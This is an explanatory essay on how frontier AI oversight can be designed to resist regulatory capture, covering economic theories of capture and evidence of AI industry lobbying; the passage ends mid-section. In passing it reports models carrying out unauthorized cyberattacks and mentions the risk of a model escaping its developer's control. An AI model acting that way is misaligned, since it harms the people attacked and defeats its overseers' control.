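# Frontier AI oversight designed to resist regulatory capture

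## What frontier AI oversight is, and what "capture" means

Frontier AI oversight is the set of rules and institutions through which governments, or private bodies working under their authority, check the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about biology. Only a handful of firms can afford the computing power needed to train the strongest ones. In October 2026, Democratic committee leaders in the US House of Representatives wrote to five of these firms about their security practices: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

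A statute needs a more precise threshold than "most capable", and drafters usually base it on computing power, revenue or spending. As the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Other drafters have left the threshold vague. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters depends on whether a company is worth $1 billion but does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out. The wording determines which companies the rules cover, so firms near the threshold have a stake in it from the first draft.

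Frontier models are dual-use technology, meaning they have civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or attacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help an intruder enter it. The US government already regards the models as possible tools for defense. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 tasks the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, with easing other agencies' access to security tools, potentially including frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress singles out the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control, the last of which requires no malicious user. Forbidding a dangerous skill would often forbid a useful one too, so an overseer has to make judgments about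 safeguards, access and timing, which others can influence.

### What an overseer can do

Governments have five basic powers over a developer: to require disclosure, to inspect, to approve or refuse, to order corrections, and to make the developer pay for harm. Most proposals before Congress combine several of them.

Disclosure means that the developer must tell the public or an agency what it knows. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, with redactions for trade secrets and security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Incident reporting is a faster form of disclosure. The House committee leaders asked the five companies to report safety incidents, including cases of models acting against their designers' intentions, within 48 hours of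 detection, the National Law Review notes. Disclosure is limited because an overseer learns only what the developer has looked for and written down.

Inspection lets outsiders gather the evidence themselves. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. In a November 30 outline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed evaluators who work inside the companies with "employee-like access", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The cyber reviews in the June executive order are voluntary.

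Under an approval system, nothing may go ahead until an authority agrees. Jayapal's framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would require approval for both companies and products. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and all of them would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

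Corrective orders apply to a model or company that is already operating or about to be. The drafts differ on who decides and how serious the risk or harm must be. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's survey, describes two versions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, and developers would have to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. Under Anthropic's narrower draft, only Commerce could act. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and it could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or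 of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Finally, liability makes the developer pay for harm after it has happened, and leaves the decision to a court. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer under federal law when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. A fine, by contrast, punishes the breach of a rule whether or not anyone was hurt.

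The five powers leave officials very different amounts of discretion. A duty to publish leaves them little, while a power to approve lets an official decide when a company may sell its main product. That gives the company a strong reason to care who the official is and what he or she believes.

### From Stigler's claim to a stricter definition

The modern argument about such influence goes back to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that the state has a monopoly on lawful coercion, and that an industry with enough political power will try to profit from the state's ability to tax, forbid and compel. Stigler named four favors an industry may seek: cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals,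 measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and legally enforced price-fixing. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator of US airlines, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. He accepted that some rules burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he called them exceptional.

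Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have identified the article with the idea ever since. The words "as a rule" have drawn the most criticism. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, lists them first among the article's weaknesses, describing them as plain overclaiming. Legal scholars still use the claim, however, and now extend it to AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler in predicting that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them.

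Two Harvard scholars have proposed a definition that is harder to satisfy. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The regulation may be the law itself or the way officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore do three things:

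- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this test, showing that a company profits from a rule is not enough to prove capture. The company may gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the company. Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation is probably the American case that comes closest, but even there they find the industry's intent and action hard to prove. They concede that such a high standard may miss some real capture, but they accept that risk because they think false diagnoses are more common.

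The account of the public interest is the hardest part to supply. Engstrom (2013) observes that every charge of capture depends on a claim about what policy would have looked like had it served the public. Carpenter has suggested, in ProMarket, inferring the public interest from the statutes that Congress passes, presidents sign and courts uphold. That works for an agency with a founding law, but it helps little with frontier AI at the federal level, where Congress has not yet passed a safety statute that officials could depart from. Critics and defenders of an AI bill have to argue directly about what the public needs, or compare the bill with state law.

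### Strong, weak and rule-blocking capture

Regulatory capture is strong if the public would be better off without the captured rule, or with a wholly new one, and weak if the rule still helps, but less than it could. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this distinction as an inequality. Let *B* be the rule's benefits, *K* its costs, and *C* the loss from capture, through either lower benefits or higher costs. Let *η* be the smallest net benefit that makes the rule worth choosing over the alternatives. Without capture, the rule is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. If it meets that condition, capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* < *η* and weak otherwise.

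Suppose a reporting rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, and *η* is zero. If capture destroys 20 of the benefits, a net benefit of 40 remains and the capture is weak. If it destroys 70, the public loses 10 on balance and the capture is strong. Strength in this sense depends on the rule's net benefit as well as the industry's influence over the regulator. A very valuable rule can still be worth keeping even when that influence is pervasive. A rule with benefits of 45 and costs of 40 becomes harmful once capture destroys 6.

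The distinction between strong and weak capture matters because people who find capture often recommend abolishing the rule, which follows only if the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare and that most agencies suffer at worst from the weak kind, which calls for repair. Their evidence comes mostly from American regulators of industries such as radio, medicines, mining and offshore oil, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

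Stigler described industries that wanted regulation to keep rivals out. An industry can also use its influence to block or weaken rules when they are drafted, applied or enforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think pressure to loosen rules is now probably far more common than pressure for barriers to entry. They also caution that loosening a rule is less likely to count as capture when elected legislators do it than when an agency does, because voters have had some say in the legislators' decision. By that reasoning, the defeat of an AI bill in Congress is weak evidence of capture without evidence of what the industry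 did to bring it about.

Rule-blocking capture can be strong or weak. When it is strong, abolishing the regulator is a poor remedy because it may give the industry what it wanted. The alternative is to replace the regulator, as the US Interior Department did with the Minerals Management Service after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

A company's request for regulation can fit either pattern, or neither. Anthropic's draft would impose new duties on Anthropic and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One cannot tell from the bill's text alone whether that amounts to capture, because the answer depends on whether the public would be less protected than under the state laws it overrides, and whether the company sought that result.

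### The situation in December 2026

The question became pressing in 2026 because frontier models carried out cyberattacks that no one had authorized, as AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress, which convenes in January 2027, to concentrate on cybersecurity, especially given recent breaches that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) made possible. The incident reports that leading laboratories have disclosed show no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths so far, according to Baker Botts. Meanwhile, the companies have been asking for rules and drafting them. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's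 draft bill and Amodei's outline followed in the autumn. The new Congress will also have rival proposals before it, ranging from federal testing standards to the permanent ban on superintelligence (AI beyond human level) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose.

Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united party would need four more. Democrats differ over licensing, charters and liability, and lawmakers have not agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones, according to AP. President Trump prefers "self-policing", the approach of the voluntary accord he signed with company leaders in September, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. But Republican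 Senator Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature, and will probably do so before it passes any statute.

Proposals for overseeing frontier developers without letting them steer the overseer fall into six main designs: licensing of models or companies, independent audit, licensed private verifiers that compete under a public standard, liability backed by insurance, industry self-regulation, and a public agency with safeguards around it. Many of the bills combine two or more.

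## How regulated firms come to shape their regulators

Economists usually explain industry influence by comparing what each side stands to gain from a rule with how hard it would be for that side to organize. This approach is part of public choice, the economic study of politics based on the assumption that voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

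The starting point is economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In Dickinson's summary, the voting public's interests are too scattered to motivate voters enough to compete with the narrow interest of a regulated industry.

Suppose a rule would raise the profits of four companies by $500 million each and cost 300 million people $10 each. The companies would gain $2 billion and the public would lose $3 billion, a net loss of $1 billion. Now suppose that a $100 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 30 percentage points. That is worth $150 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. An equally effective campaign against the rule is worth $3 to each citizen. The citizens could match the companies' $100 million for about 33 cents each, but nobody can make them pay, and those who give nothing benefit as much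 as those who give, which economists call free riding. The four companies can free ride too, but each can easily see which of the others has not paid.

Most citizens would never hear of the rule, because finding out about it would cost a typical consumer more than the rule does. The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman makes this argument in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), using Anthony Downs's idea of rational ignorance. The companies have a strong incentive to know the rule's details.

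The example assumes that the four companies want the same thing. In the same collection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that one can speak of "the industry" at all, since its members often have different goals. If the companies split two against two, much of their spending would cancel out.

### Why politicians do not give an industry everything

Stigler described the resulting influence as a market. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) restates the idea in terms of supply and demand. Groups of constituents demand transfers of wealth, usually in the form of a regulated price or a barrier to new competitors, and politicians supply them in return for votes and campaign money. In Stigler's version, the market works like an auction in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else. The winner tends to be a small group because a larger one is harder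 to organize and has to divide the gain among more members.

Peltzman thought this account gave the winner too much. In his model, a politician who sets an industry's price wants the largest possible majority. A higher price raises the industry's profit, and with it the industry's support, but it also turns consumers against the politician. Let *a* be the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, *b* the support that a one-dollar price rise costs, and *g* the profit that the industry gains from that price rise. The politician's best price satisfies the first-order condition

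*a* = *b* / *g*

At that price, a dollar of profit brings in exactly as much support as a price cut that costs the industry a dollar. If consumers object at all to higher prices, *b* is positive, so *g* must be positive too, which means the industry could still earn more at a higher price. At the price a monopolist would choose, *g* is zero, so the politician sets a lower price.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make and customers buy 120 − *p* units at price *p*. Competition would push the price down to $20, while a monopolist would charge $70 and earn $2,500. Now suppose a politician who sets the price gains one vote for each dollar of industry profit and loses 20 votes for each dollar on the price. Cutting the price from $70 to $69 lowers profit by only $1, so the politician loses one vote and gains 20. Each further cut lowers profit by more than the last, and at $60 the gains and losses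 balance. The industry keeps $2,400 of its $2,500. If consumers reacted three times as strongly, the price would fall to $40 and the profit to $1,600.

Peltzman's model predicts partial capture. An industry gets everything it wants only if higher prices lose the politician no support, and consumers get everything they want only if industry profits bring the politician no support. Peltzman adds that politicians will divide the losing side, for example by winning over some customers with subsidized prices. One can apply the model to a safety rule by replacing the price with the risk that the public bears. A politician would then tolerate some risk for the developers' sake but, if voters notice the risk, less than the developers would choose.

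Peltzman also expected politicians to favor regulating fast-growing industries, because growth leaves more wealth to redistribute. He mentions electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century and cars and drugs in the 1960s, but calls for a systematic test. But he expected politicians to gain less from regulating an industry in which a few firms already charge prices between the competitive and the monopoly level. Frontier AI is growing fast and has few leading firms, so the two predictions conflict.

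### Unlikely allies and wasted effort

An industry can make a favor politically easier for the government to grant by finding a respectable ally. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws against Sunday liquor sales in the American South. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, quietly supported them. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, gives a modern example in Lancieri and colleagues. In 2009, carmakers joined President Obama to endorse tighter fuel-economy standards, which helped them fend off foreign competitors and a patchwork of state rules.

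The free-market institute R Street applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the largest developers as the bootleggers. Compliance costs burden small firms and newcomers most, so a strict rule can protect the leaders even if its sponsors care only about safety. R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere and that the companies may share their concerns, but it thinks competition is the companies' stronger motive. It reports that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, that another ten are close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

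Given those figures, the leaders have a reason to want protection, but this is not evidence that any company has sought a safety rule for that purpose. A rule can also be good even if bootleggers support it, since the Baptists may be right about the danger. Sunstein considers companies that want the law to force their competitors to do what they already do. He argues that such a rule may leave the public better or worse off, and that the only way to tell is to examine its costs and benefits.

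Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) added a cost that earlier economists had overlooked. In the example of the four companies, the public loses $3 billion, of which $2 billion goes to the companies and $1 billion disappears. But the companies will also spend money to win the $2 billion, and the lawyers and lobbyists they hire could have produced something useful instead. If they spend $1.2 billion, society's loss rises to $2.2 billion, before counting anything their opponents spend. This spending is wasteful even when it is legal and even when it fails. Economists later named it rent-seeking, which means spending resources to gain income through political favor rather than production.

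### Jobs, information and shared outlook

After a law passes, companies can try to influence the officials who apply it. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, list several ways. Bribes are possible but uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job with the company or its law firm, or have friends there. A company can also make officials' work easier by not criticizing their agency in public, or can support the elected politicians who have power over the agency.

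Critics worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, because officials may be lenient with a company they hope will later hire them. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controls contractors too firmly may damage his chances of a second career. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a company might prefer such jobs to bribes. Bribes are secret, but hiring is public, so officials still in office can see that the company rewards lenient regulators and have reason to expect the same treatment.

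De Chiara and Schwarz find that a blanket ban on officials later working in the industry is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the official reported while in office. A ban also makes it harder to hire experts, which may be a serious problem in AI, since R Street notes that developers already have to compete for highly specialized staff. And a later industry job does not prove earlier favoritism. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice president at a regulated company, but they conclude only that capture is plausible in that case.

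*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption and often works through gaps in expertise. A company can exploit such a gap by withholding information from regulators or by supplying too much. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the second tactic "information capture". US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a company can submit masses of technical detail. Public-interest groups with few experts then find it too expensive to keep up, and officials hear mainly from the industry. A frontier developer could use either tactic because it knows far more than any outsider about how it trained and tested its models.

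Members of the public can also flood an agency with comments. Dudley describes how the comedian John Oliver criticized a proposed broadband policy on television in 2014. The Federal Communications Commission received almost 80,000 nearly identical comments, compared with 3,000 the week before, and eventually adopted the stricter regulation that Oliver's viewers wanted. Such comments can show an agency how strongly people feel, but they give it little new information.

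Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook without any pressure. James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in his chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that regulators are more open to an industry's views when they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Sunstein's term "epistemic capture" is broader and covers regulators who believe something false or only part of the truth because of whom they listen to. Both kinds are hard to prove, since an official who agrees with a company may have heard a good argument. If an AI agency hired most of its staff from the leading laboratories, they would bring their knowledge but also their friendships with people who still work there.

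### A regulator who can hide what it learns

In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published the final version of their model, which traces how a company and its regulator might collude. Laffont and Tirole study a monopoly, such as an electric utility, that Congress supervises through an agency. Events unfold as follows:

1. The company knows whether its technology is efficient or inefficient. It can also lower its costs through effort that nobody else can observe.
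2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of which technology the company has, and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot invent any.
3. Congress sees the company's costs but not its technology or its effort. It decides in advance how the company's payment will depend on those costs and on the agency's report, and how the agency's income will depend on the report.
4. The company and the agency may make a secret bargain.
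5. The agency discloses its proof or reports that it found nothing, the company chooses its effort and price, and Congress pays both.

Suppose an inefficient company needs $10 million worth of effort to reach a certain cost, while an efficient one gets there with none. If Congress cannot tell them apart, it must pay either company for the effort, because it needs the service and an inefficient company would otherwise refuse to provide it. The efficient company then keeps the $10 million as profit. Congress could stop the payment if the agency gave it proof that the company was efficient, so an efficient company, unlike an inefficient one, has a reason to buy the agency's silence.

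Whether the company can afford that silence depends on three quantities. Let *S* be the stake, meaning the profit that the company loses if the agency discloses its proof. Let *R* be the reward that the agency receives for disclosing it. Finally, suppose that giving the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the company 1 + *λ* dollars. The extra cost *λ* arises because a bribe may lead to prosecution, favors are a poor substitute for cash, and many officials dislike betraying the public. The company can therefore offer the agency at most *S* / (1 + *λ*), and collusion does not pay if

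*R* ≥ *S* / (1 + *λ*)

Lawmakers can counter capture in three ways: by reducing how much a firm stands to gain or lose from the overseer's decision, rewarding the overseer for disclosing information, or making collusion harder.

Suppose one of the four companies from the earlier example has $500 million at stake and must spend $5 to give the agency $1 of benefit. Congress would have to pay the agency $100 million for a single honest finding. If Congress is willing to pay only $1 million, it must either reduce the company's stake to $5 million or raise the company's cost to $500 per dollar of benefit. Rewards alone are therefore unlikely to protect an overseer from capture when a single decision can delay a frontier developer's main product.

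In the model, Congress responds to the risk of capture by lowering the company's stake in the regulator's decision. It ties the company's payment less closely to its costs, so an efficient company earns less from keeping its efficiency secret but also has less reason to economize. An AI law could similarly lower the stake by letting an overseer restrict one dangerous function of a model without blocking the whole product, though this might also weaken the company's incentive to make the model safe before the review. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole (1989) show that limits on a regulator's powers affect its incentive to side with interest groups, since a regulator cannot sell a favor it has no power to grant.

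Rewards for disclosure can include promotion and professional standing as well as money. But an auditor who depends on a company for future work may lose that client by reporting bad news, so the company may get silence without offering anything extra. Lawmakers can discourage collusion by requiring officials to wait before taking industry jobs, publishing records of officials' meetings with companies, or sending a second inspector who might find what the first one hid. They can also divide the work between separate regulators or give public-interest groups a formal role, known as tripartism.

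In Laffont and Tirole's model, unlike in Stigler's auction, the highest bidder does not always win. An interest group can get an agency to hide evidence, but not to present evidence it does not have. Laffont and Tirole therefore find that a group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed. They also find that pressure from opposing groups may add up rather than cancel out, so adding a second lobby does not reliably offset the first. If a company wants the agency to hide one kind of evidence and an environmental group wants it to hide another, Congress may end up knowing less than if only one of them had influence.

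Laffont and Tirole's model leaves out some problems that matter for AI. They assume that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification, and that the agency has a fixed chance of finding the truth. They also assume that the company knows its own technology. A frontier developer may not know everything its AI system can do, so an overseer has to make sure someone looks for dangerous abilities, in addition to preventing anyone from hiding them.

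### What the historical evidence supports

Carpenter and Moss complain that formal models of this kind come without empirical tests. Several well-known pieces of evidence also fall short of their own three-part test, which requires proof of the industry's intent, its actions, and harm to the public interest. For example, in 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to take the railroads' view more and more as it grew older. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but it contains only an interested observer's prediction and doesn't show what the commission later did.

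A related mistake is to infer a rule's purpose from its effects. Stigler recommended that method, but the economist Roger Noll objected that every policy redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter describes how an honest regulator can appear to favor large firms. A drug regulator has more data on established companies than on new ones, which gives it good reason to trust the established ones more. He and his colleagues found that this explanation fits the behavior of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) better than Stigler's theory does. Similarly, if an AI regulator approved models from established developers faster, that alone would not prove capture.

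The history of deregulation poses a different problem for the theory, because industries sometimes lose rules that benefit them. In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railroads. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railroads and the businesses that shipped goods, which stood to gain, did little to support it. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee that its plan frightened his members, most of whom had truckers in their districts, and the White House dropped it. That outcome fit the theory, but in 1975 Ford, by then president, revived the plan, and within five years Congress had enacted all of it. Peltzman thinks that circumstances had changed. Inflation had made falling prices politically attractive, and the government was losing billions of dollars on a bankrupt railroad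 it had taken over. The existing system had become too expensive to keep, and the truckers' lobby largely fell apart.

Governments also adopt rules that industries oppose. Sunstein, who ran the White House regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, rejects Stigler's general claim as "a kind of fairy tale". One of his examples is a 2014 rule that required rearview cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, despite strong opposition from carmakers. He says regulators adopted such rules mainly because they believed the rules would do more good than harm. Sunstein helped make some of the rules he lists and chose the examples, so they show that industry does not always win, but not how often it does.

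Carpenter replies that Stigler had other kinds of regulation in mind, such as controls on who may enter a trade. But Carpenter finds counterexamples there too. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 made it more expensive to enter the industry, yet the established companies that stood to gain most from them "fought these laws tooth and nail".

Peltzman offers a way to reconcile these cases with the theory. He argues that industries often resist new regulation but usually gain a prominent role in how an agency works once it exists. If he is right, a developer's position on an AI bill is a poor guide to its later influence, because a company that fought the bill may still come to shape how officials apply it.

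Some regulatory failures involve no industry influence. The economist Andrei Shleifer, also cited in Lancieri and colleagues, criticizes the FDA for pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clots in seven million doses. He argues that the agency faces severe consequences if a few people die from a vaccine, but none if thousands become infected for lack of one. An AI agency could become too cautious for the same reason, and shielding it from developers would not help.

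### Four questions for any design

The theory cannot predict whether a particular agency will be captured, but it does identify where the pressure is likely to come from. That suggests four questions to ask about any proposal for overseeing frontier AI:

1. How much is the decision worth to the firm? A company will spend more to influence a decision that can block its main product than one that requires it to publish a report.

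2. Who holds the information? If only the developer can run the important tests, the overseer depends on what the developer chooses to examine and share. Independent access to the models reduces that dependence, provided that the overseer has staff who can use it.

3. Who chooses and pays the overseer? An inspector whose next contract or job depends on the developer has a reason to stay silent, even if the developer never asks for silence.

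4. Who can overrule the overseer? Courts and legislators can correct an agency that favors industry, but companies can also turn to them to stop an agency that does not. The court approval that Anthropic's draft bill requires, for example, guards against arbitrary decisions but also gives the developer a second chance to prevent the action.

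## The evidence on industry influence over AI rules

The effects of lobbying on AI rules are hard to measure. Much of the lobbying happens in private, and many of the rules are still drafts, so nobody can compare a finished rule with the one that officials would otherwise have written. Researchers have worked around this by interviewing people close to the process, categorizing the content of news reports and analyzing the comments that companies file with agencies.

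### What policy experts report

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the interviewees worked at American think tanks, advocacy groups or universities. One was a congressional staffer, another was a former staffer, and four worked in Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

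| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and collaboration | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
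| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favors to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the bodies that write rules or standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting came first because interviewees thought companies could win an argument by choosing its subject. Their examples included the claim that regulation would make the United States lose its "AI arms race" with China, and voluntary safety policies that lawmakers might later copy into law. A former congressional staffer said companies also like to argue over technical details. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better than its critics and can always produce more.

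Most interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One pointed out that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it becomes less convincing as sales grow. The other thought the cost of complying with a rule would hardly deter a rival that could afford a billion-dollar training run.

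Most interviewees also did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had, since the debates were still going on. Their counts record what experts perceived, and the list they showed interviewees may have prompted some of the answers. Mentions of agenda-setting in 15 interviews are a good reason to look for it, but they do not establish that it changed any rule. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they shared no single account of the public interest that could be used to judge a change.

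### Meetings, money and jobs

Public records confirm that industry has far more access to officials than anyone else. According to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. One interviewee reported that companies accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year. Officials drafting rules for a new technology have to talk to its makers, but the imbalance becomes a problem if they hear from nobody who can tell them when a company is wrong.

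Election money is harder to interpret. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One of the experts said that many elected officials understood this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports of a larger effort before the 2026 midterm elections, in which Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg put tens of millions of dollars behind a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The paper also reports that Elon Musk gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, though his interests in cars, rockets and social media make it impossible to say how much of that concerned AI.

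Campaign spending totals may understate the effect of industry money, because a legislator who believes that a fund will finance an opponent may drop a bill before the fund has spent anything. The totals may also overstate the effect, because donors often support candidates who already agree with them.

The evidence of a revolving door is clearer. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The sequence is suggestive, but no public evidence connects the aide to the second seat. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. Several expected them to matter more once an agency had rules to interpret, because a company's success might then depend on how officials interpreted a single line.

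### Coding the news for capture

Birhane and colleagues have also tried to catalog the methods that companies use. Their list contains 27 mechanisms in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and donations;
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door or officials' shares in regulated companies;
- pressure on other firms, for example by recruiting small businesses to oppose a rule;
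- evasion of the law;
- influence over research and public debate.

Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They combined their notes with earlier research, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, into a list, which the team then applied to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection its members had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the British, South Korean and French AI summits, the first of which coincided with the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two team members coded each article separately, copied out the supporting passages and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

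They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in all but 11 of the articles. The most common kinds were influence over research and debate, and evasion of the law. The most frequent justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers are uncertain because they depend on the coders' judgment and the choice of articles. Before their discussions, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had chosen none of the same ones. They reached agreement through discussion, but another team might have agreed on different answers. The choice of articles also made a large difference, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of the articles from the team's own collection and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, since routine lobbying seldom makes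 the news.

The definition is also broad. It covers exaggerated claims about a technology and breaches of copyright or privacy law as mechanisms of capture. In Carpenter and Moss's sense, a company that breaks a rule redirects it only if officials let the breach stand often enough to change what the rule means in practice. Birhane and colleagues fear this outcome, but news articles about alleged breaches cannot confirm it. The researchers say their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect rules. Their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency therefore goes well beyond what the 100 articles can support. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a checklist for investigators.

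### What companies put in writing

Comments on proposed rules leave a better record, because agencies publish them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used them to look for information capture, the tactic of overwhelming officials with technical material. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Removing duplicates, mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against more than 100 comments they had labeled by hand.

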